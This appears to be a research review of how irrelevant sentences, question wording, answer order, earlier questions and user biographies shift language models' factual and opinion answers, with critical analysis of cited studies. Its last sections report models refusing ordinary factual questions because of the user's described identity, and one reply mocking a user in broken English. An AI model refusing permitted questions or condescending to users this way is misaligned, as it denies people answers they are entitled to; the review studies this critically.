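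When GPT-4o chose from four answer options, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. The options are relevant to the question because they narrow the choice to a list that contains the right answer, which also makes the task easier. If GPT-4o knew 35% of the answers and guessed blindly among the options on the rest, its accuracy would rise to 51%.

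Most of the improvement in ECE probably came from accuracy rising toward the model's confidence. GPT-4o's average confidence was at most roughly 80% without the options and, given the low ECE, must have been between 70% and 77% with them. On the easier TriviaQA questions, where the model already got 90% right, the options raised its ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. The study is evidence that answer format affects calibration, but it doesn't show how an unrelated sentence would affect it.

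### Using stability to estimate confidence

Researchers also use neutral text to find out which answers to trust. They reason that adding an irrelevant sentence shouldn't change a model's answer if the model has learned the fact, but may change it if the model hasn't.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a score called cross-contextual consistency, or C3. It compares a model's answers to the bare question with its answers after neutral sentences, mostly on the question's topic. When answers fall into clear categories, their formula reduces to

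C3 = 1 − ½ × Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²

Here pₐ is the share of responses giving answer a without the sentences, and qₐ is the share with them. If Liverpool's share falls from 90% to 50% and Napoli's rises from 10% to 50%, C3 is 0.84. The calculation needs no answer key, and it works on models whose internal probabilities are not public.

The table shows averages over 16 models on SimpleQA and on the statistics questions from MMLU.

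| Confidence measure | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | MMLU statistics: ECE | MMLU statistics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.166 | 0.823 | 0.338 | 0.597 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.393 | 0.792 | 0.382 | 0.577 |
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.490 | 0.378 | 0.496 |

On SimpleQA, C3 had by far the lowest ECE, but it was only slightly better than plain agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models got most of these questions wrong, so a measure can get a much better ECE there just by giving lower scores overall. For GPT-4.1, C3 had a better ECE than agreement (0.203 against 0.239) but a worse AUROC (0.742 against 0.762). On the statistics questions, C3 was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

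Unrelated text worked less well than on-topic sentences. When Wu and colleagues used random web text on SimpleQA, ECE was 0.247 and AUROC was 0.801. This AUROC is almost the same as for repeating the question, so the unrelated text added little information about which answers were right.

The formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that splits evenly between Liverpool and Napoli on both forms, although the model is guessing. Models that scatter their answers widely should therefore score high on SimpleQA and look badly overconfident, but the table shows a low ECE, so the actual calculation may have differed from the printed formula. A simpler version, Σₐ pₐqₐ, measures how often an answer without the added sentence matches one with it, and would give the evenly split model a score of 0.5. This version had an ECE of 0.155 and an AUROC of 0.813 on SimpleQA.

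### Paraphrases and misleading suggestions

Rewording the question can serve the same purpose as adding text. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 12 answers per question from GPT-3.5, either by asking one wording 12 times or by spreading the 12 answers over several paraphrases. They then used the variation among the answers to predict errors. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of these predictions was 0.835 with one wording and 0.874 with four wordings asked three times each. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it rose from 0.692 with one wording to 0.720 with six wordings asked twice each.

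Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but be badly calibrated if half its answers were wrong. Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens, which helped less than paraphrasing.

The method separates variation among answers to the same wording from variation between wordings. With three answers per wording, about 33% of the variation would fall between wordings by chance alone. For Llama 2-Chat on TriviaQA, the figure was 46%, so the wording had some effect. Newer models may behave differently.

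Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with paraphrases doing slightly worse than repeated questions on all six of their tests. But on one arithmetic test, paraphrasing's ECE is exactly 0.015 higher than that of repeated questions, and its AUROC is exactly 0.020 lower, for all 16 models. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a pattern, so the paraphrasing figures are poor evidence against Cox and colleagues. These figures and the puzzle about the formula are also reasons to want an independent replication of C3.

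In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) used misleading suggestions instead of neutral text, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. They lowered the model's confidence according to how much the suggestions shifted its answers and confidence, which cut average ECE from 23% to 7%. With GPT-4o-mini, the ECE of answer probabilities fell from 0.206 to between 0.028 and 0.041, depending on the type of suggestion. Stated confidence hardly improved, with an ECE of 0.119 before and 0.109 to 0.122 after. They also tuned the method's two settings on 200 questions with known answers per test, so stability alone doesn't account for the whole gain. And because a claim about Wikipedia is some evidence, a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily guessing.

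### Stable false answers

The main problem with using stability as a sign of correctness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If a model has learned that Napoli came second, it may answer Napoli whatever sentence comes before the question. C3 would then be 1, the highest possible score. Testing additional neutral sentences wouldn't reveal the error, because the answer would stay the same.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They label a question "biased" if the models perform below the median on it but their answers are more stable than the median. The statistics questions included a significant cluster of these, which helps explain why C3 did so poorly there. They suggest that certain statistical concepts trigger misconceptions that several models share.

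Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the most extreme result, an ECE of 0.818 on the statistics questions with C3, so its answers were very stable and mostly wrong. The paper's other scores imply that it usually got only about one question in six right, which is worse than guessing among four options. When it was also prompted for a confidence score, it apparently got nearly three in five right. The prompt format or the grading therefore probably produced many of the stable wrong answers, and the model may have held fewer false beliefs about statistics than this score suggests.

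How much stability reveals also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose that 90% of a model's right answers are stable, and so are 50% of its wrong ones. On a test where the model gets 80% right, the probability that a stable answer is correct is

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.88

On a test where the model gets only 20% right, the same calculation gives 0.31, so a stable answer is more likely to be wrong than right, though still more likely to be right than an unstable one. To turn a stability score into a probability of being correct, a researcher therefore needs questions that have known answers and are about as hard for the model as the ones it will be asked in use.

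## Do question wording and answer format shift models as they shift people?

Question wording and answer format shift models' answers, often more than people's, but the direction is much harder to predict. The same change can push one model towards "yes" and another towards "no". Most of the evidence comes from opinion questions, which have no correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy.

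### Five survey effects in nine models

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of models and people. They took opinion questions from a long-running American survey panel and changed them in five ways known to affect people's answers. The nine models included three base versions of Llama 2, which had only learned to continue text, and the same three after further training as chat assistants. The others were Solar (a variant of the largest Llama 2) and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model answered each version of a question 50 times, with a single letter each time.

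A model matched people on an effect if its average change across questions was statistically significant and in the human direction. The size of the change didn't matter. Counting from the full results gives this picture:

| Change to the question | Usual effect on people | Models that matched | Significant opposite effect | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest one answer ("Wouldn't you agree…?") | More people choose it | 6 | 1 | 2 |
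| Remove the middle option | People move to the mild options beside it | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Add "don't know" | Fewer people choose the middle option | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse the options | More people choose whatever comes first | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Replace "allow" wording with "forbid" wording | Fewer people forbid than refuse to allow | 1 | 3 | 5 |

About half of the 45 combinations of model and effect matched the human pattern, far more than chance would produce, but no model matched it on all five effects. In nine combinations, the model shifted significantly in the opposite direction.

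Models also reacted to typing errors and to scrambled letters inside words, as in "Do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser", though such changes supposedly don't affect people's answers. All nine models changed their answers significantly on at least some sets of questions. On the questions used to test agreement, scrambled letters changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by an average of 28.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the suggestive wording.

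Some of these results are weaker than they look. The three base models had the largest effects in the wrong direction on the "forbid" questions, between 42 and 60 points, but they rarely produced a usable answer. Llama 2 7B needed about 7,000 attempts to give 50 valid letters, so its results come from less than 1% of its output. There were also only 40 pairs of "allow" and "forbid" questions, and some pairs differed in much more than the verb. In one pair, one question called voting "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" and the other called it "a fundamental right".

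The option-order results deserve the least weight because the printed formula doesn't isolate the effect of order. The researchers converted answers to the reversed list back to the original letters, so the formula compares how often a model chose option D when D came first with how often it chose option A when A came first. That difference also depends on which option is more popular.

The researchers relied on earlier studies for the claim that people ignore typing errors, and didn't test people on these questions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did test people in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They gave the same changed instructions to five models and to paid American participants, asking both to rate how offensive some texts were and to name the emotion in others. New answer labels changed both groups' responses. Models were more sensitive than people to typing errors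 and reversed labels, according to the paper's summary.

But people were affected too. Reversing the labels significantly changed their offensiveness ratings, and misspelled labels significantly changed their emotion judgments. These tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat all responses as independent although each person judged about 20 texts. With only ten people per text and version, the study also can't measure small differences well. Still, it suggests that earlier work exaggerated how much more easily models are swayed than people.

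### Option order

Human preferences for the first or last option are usually small, averaging about 2 points in the Gallup telephone polls described earlier. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found larger effects in models. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, repeating each form of each question 25 times. When they reversed the order of the options, all nine models more often chose the option that had moved from first to last. The increases ranged from 5% to 2,027%.

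The largest figure, for Llama-3.1-8B, is a relative change, so it depends heavily on the starting point. Each model answered 1,550 times per form, so a rise from 20 choices to 425 would be an increase of about 2,000% but only 26 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about the numbers attached to the options. In its table, "1=Very important" keeps its number when it moves to the end of the list, but according to the accompanying text, the numbers stay in place. If the text is right, the experiment changed the option's number as well as its position.

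*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answered survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted the models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards the options listed later.

These models read the options as text but favoured the last one, as people tend to do when they hear options read aloud. People reading a printed list tend to favour the first option slightly. The preference for the last option does not hold across models, however. *SCOPE* (2025) examined several older models on multiple-choice test questions. With four options, the ChatGPT and Llama models most often favoured the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to favouring the end of the list. A correction based on one test may therefore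 make the results of another worse.

The order of the answer options can also make a model appear to have an opinion. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which adjusting for the order and labels of the options moved models' survey answers towards an even spread. If a model chooses each option equally often once every order appears equally often, its apparent preference came from how the options were arranged.

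Changes to the middle and "don't know" options had less consistent effects in Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment. Larger models moved towards the centre when the list included a middle option, but no model consistently did so when "don't know" was removed. Adding "This is very important to my research!" and a warning not to refuse had no effect on the larger models or slightly reduced their refusals, but it made Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B refuse more often.

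### Do models tend to agree?

Tjuatja and colleagues' test of agreement has a flaw, as Braun (2025) points out in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Questions that begin "Wouldn't you agree" are ambiguous, because it isn't always clear what "yes" means in reply. Braun instead used simple judgments about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid, which have correct answers. Five models answered each question in several forms:

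- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the choices.
- Agree: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagree: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Braun also used a plain yes-or-no form and a "Don't you agree" form, and concludes that the models have no tendency to agree, but that in English they are biased towards the word "no", regardless of what it means in the question. For example, GPT-4o answered "no" 2,145 times in the plain yes-or-no form, but chose the equivalent option only 1,265 times in the neutral form.

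The counts for the "disagree" form don't support the second part of that conclusion. In that form, "no" means the clause is valid, but Braun compares the count of "no" answers with the count of "void" answers in the neutral form. In the neutral form, GPT-4o chose the first option ("valid" in this example) 2,129 times out of 3,394. If it were perfectly consistent, it would answer "no" 2,129 times in the "disagree" form, and Braun's comparison would show a 68% increase in "no" answers. It answered "no" only 1,476 times.

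The table instead shows how often each model accepted the statement, calculated from Braun's English counts. The last column is the "agree" figure minus the "disagree" figure. It is positive if a model answers "yes" too often across the two forms, and negative if it answers "no" too often.

| Model | Neutral form (%) | "Do you agree?" (%) | "Do you disagree?" (%) | Excess of "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
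| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 67 | 41 | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 42 | 22 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 75 | 47 | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 38 | 8 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 42 | 43 | −2 |

The "agree" and "disagree" forms both made every model less likely to accept the statement than the neutral form did. When the two forms are compared with each other, four of the five models also answered "yes" too often, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Their excess was 20 to 30 points, well above the gap of about 5 points that people showed on the better of the two 2025 survey panels. GPT-4o showed almost no excess.

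The same calculation gives an excess of "yes" answers for all five models in Polish, from 7 to 62 points, but the results in German are mixed. Braun used one wording per form and only legal texts, so these figures may not carry over to other subjects. Newer models may also behave differently.

As with people, the effect on accuracy depends on the test. On one set of contract clauses, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly accepted only 9 statements in the neutral form, so rejecting more statements made it less accurate. On another set, Mistral Small wrongly accepted 40 (48%), and rejecting more made it more accurate.

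### Facts and opinions

A known fact might be expected to hold an answer in place better than a vague opinion does. Kamal and colleagues, who compared seven kinds of prompt change, tested this with three factual tests and three sets of questions about politics and values. For each question, they measured consistency, the share of versions that got the model's most common answer:

C = (number of versions with the most common answer) / (number of valid versions)

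If a model answers Liverpool in six versions of a question and Napoli in two, C is 0.75. C averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
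| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Answers to factual questions seem to be more stable, but mainly when the presentation of the answer options changes. Replacing words with synonyms affected both kinds of question equally.

The option-order figures are suspiciously low. With four options, a question's consistency can't fall below 0.25, so an average of 0.485 means the models kept the same answer throughout on at most 31% of the factual questions. That would be surprising, since one of the tests covers school science. The paper describes converting substituted labels, such as "1" for "A", back to the original letters, but doesn't clearly describe a similar step for shuffled options. If the researchers compared letters without that step, a model that always chose Liverpool would look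 inconsistent because Liverpool's letter kept changing. Without option order, the averages are 0.910 and 0.863, so the difference between facts and opinions shrinks but doesn't disappear.

The answer options may explain part of the remaining difference. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" barely changes the opinion, but it counts as much as a move from Liverpool to Napoli.

The study covered four open model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) without naming exact versions. All answers were forced choices at temperature 0. These settings can matter. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of real populations, using the average squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its difference from Americans was 0.022 with random sampling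 but 0.188 at temperature 0. By the same measure, Germany and Iran differ by 0.069.

### Separating the verdict, the word and its position

Suppose a model answers "no" to the question "Do you approve of this action? Answer yes or no." It may disapprove of the action, favour the word "no", or favour whichever option comes last. One answer can't distinguish these possibilities, so Huang, who asked ten models about moral dilemmas, designed a set of question forms to separate them.

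Each dilemma offers two courses of action. One does some harm or breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit, and the other follows the rule. The first step is to ask the question twice, once with "approve" and once with "oppose". "Yes" to the first question and "no" to the second both favour the beneficial but rule-breaking action. Let p₊ be the probability of favouring the action when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

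z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The bias, b, is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". A consistent model has a b of zero, whatever its stance.

The second step is to reverse the order in which the instruction prints "yes" and "no". Here is an invented example:

| Printed order | Favours the action when asked "approve?" (p₊) | Favours the action when asked "oppose?" (p₋) | z | b |
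|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes or no" | 0.35 | 0.85 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| "No or yes" | 0.45 | 0.75 | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The model slightly favours the action in both rows. It also leans towards "no", and more strongly when "no" comes last. Huang splits the first row's bias into two parts:

position = (−0.50 − (−0.30)) / 2 = −0.10
word = (−0.50 + (−0.30)) / 2 = −0.40

The model slightly favours the last option and favours the word "no" much more. These two biases add up to the −0.50 that an ordinary test with "yes or no" would have measured.

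The word "yes" always carries an affirmative verdict, so a pull towards the word still can't be separated from a pull towards affirming. The third step therefore replaces the words with letters, for example "A for yes or B for no". Huang varies the verb, the meaning of each letter and the printed order independently, which gives eight forms. Averaging over them in different ways separates the model's stance from any pull towards a letter, a position or the affirmative verdict. Huang calls the pull towards the affirmative verdict "verdict attachment". A model with strong verdict attachment tends to choose whichever letter means "yes", whether asked if it approves or if it opposes.

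### Two models with opposite problems

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91. On average, it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the bias, and its position at the end of the list accounted for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, the model's verdict attachment was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so it apparently had no general preference for rejecting things. The apparent bias shrank by 0.70 when the model reasoned first.

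The exact figure of −0.91 is uncertain because many of the model's replies didn't fit the required format. Only 43% of the planned sets of four forms were complete. The missing answers are unlikely to have caused all of a bias this large, but they could have changed its size.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, at −0.08. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58), the largest of any model. This means it chose the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, whereas consistent answers would have given 50%. In the ordinary test, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled a bias towards the affirmative verdict.

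The effect persisted when Huang replaced A and B with other pairs of labels, including numbers and symbols, but it depended on the "approve" and "oppose" wording. In a supplementary experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question, rather than changing one verb, so that "yes" favoured the opposite course of action. Luna's verdict attachment then fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and zero was within the margin of error. The effect is best understood as a hidden reaction to one style of question, since a general tendency to say yes should have survived the rewriting.

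A low bias can also mean only that the questions were easy for the model to decide. Huang describes the probabilities with a logistic curve:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m) / s))
p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m) / s))

Here θ is the model's stance, estimated from separate numerical ratings, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. If m and s are both 0.2 and the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 46 points. If the model instead strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), they are 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of 4 points. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the probabilities are so close to 1 that the pull barely changes them, an effect called saturation.

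This distinction changes how to interpret the results for two of the models with small biases. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 main dilemmas, and the word still hardly shifted its answers, so it seems to have been robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its low bias score is much weaker evidence of robustness.

Huang also removed the answer options. Models described in their own words what they would do, and separate models classified each description. Two families of classifier both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same text. This shows that the decisions were easy to identify, but not that they reflected a stable view. The median correlation of 0.87 between the numerical ratings and the free-text decisions is better evidence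 of a stable view.

### Applying the same test to facts

Huang's dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the biases don't show how often a model would get a fact wrong. The same design would work for true-or-false questions. A researcher could replace the "approve" and "oppose" wordings with "Is it true that Liverpool came second in Group C?" and "Is it false that Liverpool came second in Group C?", then vary the printed order and use letters in place of "yes" and "no", as before.

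Now p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model's answer treats the statement as true. If the model answers "yes" to the first question 60% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time, then z is 0.50 and b is −0.30. Since the statement is true, the model's accuracy is 60% on the first question, 90% on the second and (1 + z) / 2 = 75% on average.

Each fact also needs a false statement, such as "Napoli came second in Group C", to separate a bias towards "no" from difficulty understanding the question, since a question containing "false" may be harder to understand. Difficulty would lower accuracy on both the true and the false statement, while a bias towards "no" would raise accuracy on one and lower it on the other. Eight forms of each statement make 16 prompts per fact, or 320 calls if each prompt is run 20 times. The set should include facts that the model sometimes gets wrong,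 because its answers on facts it knows well would be too consistent to reveal a bias.

Running the whole set with and without an irrelevant sentence would show which part of the answer the sentence affects. Suppose the 60% falls to 50% after a sentence about library opening hours, and the 90% rises to 100%. The bias would grow from −0.30 to −0.50, but z would remain 0.50. If the only question were "Is it true?", the result would look like a 10-point loss of accuracy, although the sentence had only made the model more likely to say "no".

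## Do earlier questions and details about the user change factual answers?

Details about the user can change whether a model answers a factual question correctly. The largest drops in accuracy come from models released in 2024, and in many cases the model refused to answer instead of giving a false answer. Earlier questions can change answers too, but most of that evidence comes from opinion questions or simulated survey respondents, where there is no answer key.

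### The same two questions in both orders

A chat works much like a questionnaire, because each question follows others and the prompt includes the model's own earlier answers. In people, question-order effects show one surprisingly exact regularity. Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B. Let D₁ be the probability that someone answers yes to one and no to the other when A comes first, and D₂ the same probability when B comes first. The QQ equality is

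D₁ = D₂

In a 1997 Gallup poll, the order of the names changed Clinton's and Gore's honesty ratings by 7 or 8 points. But the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Under the QQ equality, this share is the same in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that the equality held closely in 72 human datasets, most of them from national surveys.

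QQ stands for "quantum question", because Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory. It doesn't follow that anything quantum happens in people's heads. Kang proves that a simple habit of repetition would also produce it. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the probability of disagreement is

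(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the order of the questions. With r = 0.55, the formula gives the right disagreement for the Gallup poll. It also predicts ratings of 58% for Gore and 60% for Clinton when each is asked about second, close to the actual 60% and 57%. But the same habit should cause larger order effects when the two men's ratings differ more when asked about first, and Kang cites an analysis of human data that found a correlation of only 0.04. The equality therefore describes people's answers well but doesn't explain them.

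In July 2026 Kang tested the equality on one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys. Kang asked the first question and read the probabilities of the two possible answers. Kang then wrote each answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question, and weighted the results by the probability of the first answer. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions reversed. For the 13 pairs with answers labelled A and B, Kang also swapped the labels.

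The probability of disagreement differed between the two orders by more than 0.02 for 13 of the 18 pairs and by less for the other five. These results are weak evidence of how the model reached its answers, because 17 pairs were saturated, meaning more than half of the measured probabilities were above 0.99 or below 0.01. When Kang instead told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, 7 of 8 pairs were saturated.

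A saturated model can satisfy the equality trivially. On one pair of questions, the model always answered no to both when the second question came first. In the other order, it answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. The order changed each question's "yes" share by 39 points, but the equality still held exactly because the two answers always matched in either order.

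Even the 0.39 is misleading, because it averages two very different results. Kang's other figures imply that the probability was about 0.68 with one assignment of the labels A and B and 0.09 with the other. On a different pair, swapping the labels moved D₁ − D₂ from −0.56 to +0.92.

Researchers should therefore be careful about reading token probabilities as survey percentages. A token probability of 0.39 describes what one model would do with one exact prompt, whereas 39% in a survey summarises many different people. No prompt here had a probability of 0.39. Kang recommends checking for saturation and swapping the labels before interpreting such numbers. Saturation does not prevent researchers from measuring accuracy on factual questions, but it can hide the influence of earlier questions on those answers too.

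### Question order with simulated respondents

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a 36-question media survey as invented Koreans, each with a short life story. Each prompt contained the whole survey. For 1,141 of these personas, the researchers ran the survey three times in a fixed order and once in an order shuffled separately for each persona. The table compares the first fixed-order run with the shuffled one. Its YouTube and short-video rows include only personas who used streaming services.

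| Share who use it | Real survey (%) | Fixed order (%) | Shuffled order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Streaming services | 89.2 | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| Messaging apps | 92.5 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| YouTube | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

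No two fixed runs differed by more than 2.8 points on any question, so the rises for short videos (26.7 points), subscriptions, generative AI and social networks are all far outside the noise. The question about short videos normally came right after those about streaming and YouTube, and Kim and Cho suggest this order may partly explain its low figure.

Shuffling the question order reduced the average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but the whole improvement came from the question about short videos. On the other seven questions, the average error rose from 14.0 to 15.5 points. A random order removes the influence of one particular sequence but does not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

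The experiment shows that order affects simulated respondents' answers, but it can't show how often order would make a model get a fact wrong, because there is no true answer to whether an invented person watches short videos. Zhang and colleagues' test with a history of 20 unrelated questions, described earlier, is more direct evidence on factual answers.

### Wikipedia paragraphs and political opinions

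D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. The test scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis, where higher scores mean more right-wing on the first and more authoritarian on the second. The articles covered six everyday objects, six kinds of music and six American presidents. For each paragraph, they combined ten wordings of the request with four ways of pressing the model to take a side.

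The main model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The paragraph about tables moved its economic score 1.19 points to the right, and the paragraphs about the six objects moved that score by an average of 0.9 points. Among the objects, the paragraph about sinks moved the social score the most, by 0.97 points. The paragraph about Donald Trump moved the economic score by 5.25 points and the social score by 3.01. In some answers the model wrote as if it were the object, as in "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends), I don't have personal beliefs".

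The objects have no bearing on economic policy, but gospel music, which moved the social score by 1.46 points, has religious associations that might be relevant to social questions. All six objects moved the economic score in the same direction, so the effect may have little to do with the particular objects. Any paragraph before the question might have the same effect, and the study had no control with meaningless text of equal length. Object paragraphs had little effect on the two Mistral models in the study. These results concern opinions in small models and don't show that a paragraph about sinks would change a factual answer.

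### Who seems to be asking

Survey answers can depend on who asks the questions, which researchers call an interviewer effect. With a language model, the user takes the interviewer's place. The closest equivalent experiment adds a short biography of the user to a factual question without changing the question.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. In one comparison, they wrote user biographies that differed in education but kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

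| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
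| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower on SciQ when the biography described a less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's score hardly changed. Every biography lowered Llama 3's score, and the drop was larger for the more educated American than for the less educated one. In another part of the study, which used different biographies of highly educated Americans, Llama 3 got about 90% right on the same test. The wording of a biography can therefore matter more than the education it describes.

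Refusals account for some of Claude's drop in accuracy. Across the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. One SciQ question was about which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude answered "nuclear" without a biography, but when the biography described a Russian villager, it said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing.

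None of these biographies changes the correct answer, but they could reasonably affect its style. Alexei, a villager who writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", may prefer short words. When he described a bar graph and asked for its name, Claude correctly replied "A bar graph, Alexei", but in insulting imitation broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

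### Later tests with more models

No strict replication has followed, but *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader experiment with six models and five tests. Besides SimpleQA and GPQA, the researchers used TriviaQA (general knowledge), TabFact (statements to check against a table) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe). They put a randomly chosen description of the user before each question, for example that the user was an aspiring shipbroker. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

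| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | GPQA | TabFact | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −7.1 | −27.6 | −3.7 | +1.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −2.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −3.2 | −8.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −2.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.6 | −3.3 |

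Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest of the three Claude models, did much worse than the other five models. The accuracy of those five changed by about 3 points or less, except on the biomedical questions, where every model lost accuracy. All of these models have newer successors, so the figures may not hold for current models.

The researchers had also instructed every model to be an objective question-answering assistant, which reduced the effect. An unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its starting value without that instruction and by 0.3% with it.

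Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding the description changed whether a model answered correctly. In 868 of them, the model responded that it lacked the knowledge to answer. In 206, it refused because the question didn't seem relevant to the user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds. For example, a model wouldn't tell a "skilled safecracker" which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece). In 35 cases, the model took the description as its own identity. These categories overlap, but they show that much of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. A refusal leaves the user without an answer but doesn't add a false statement, so a test should count refusals and false answers separately.

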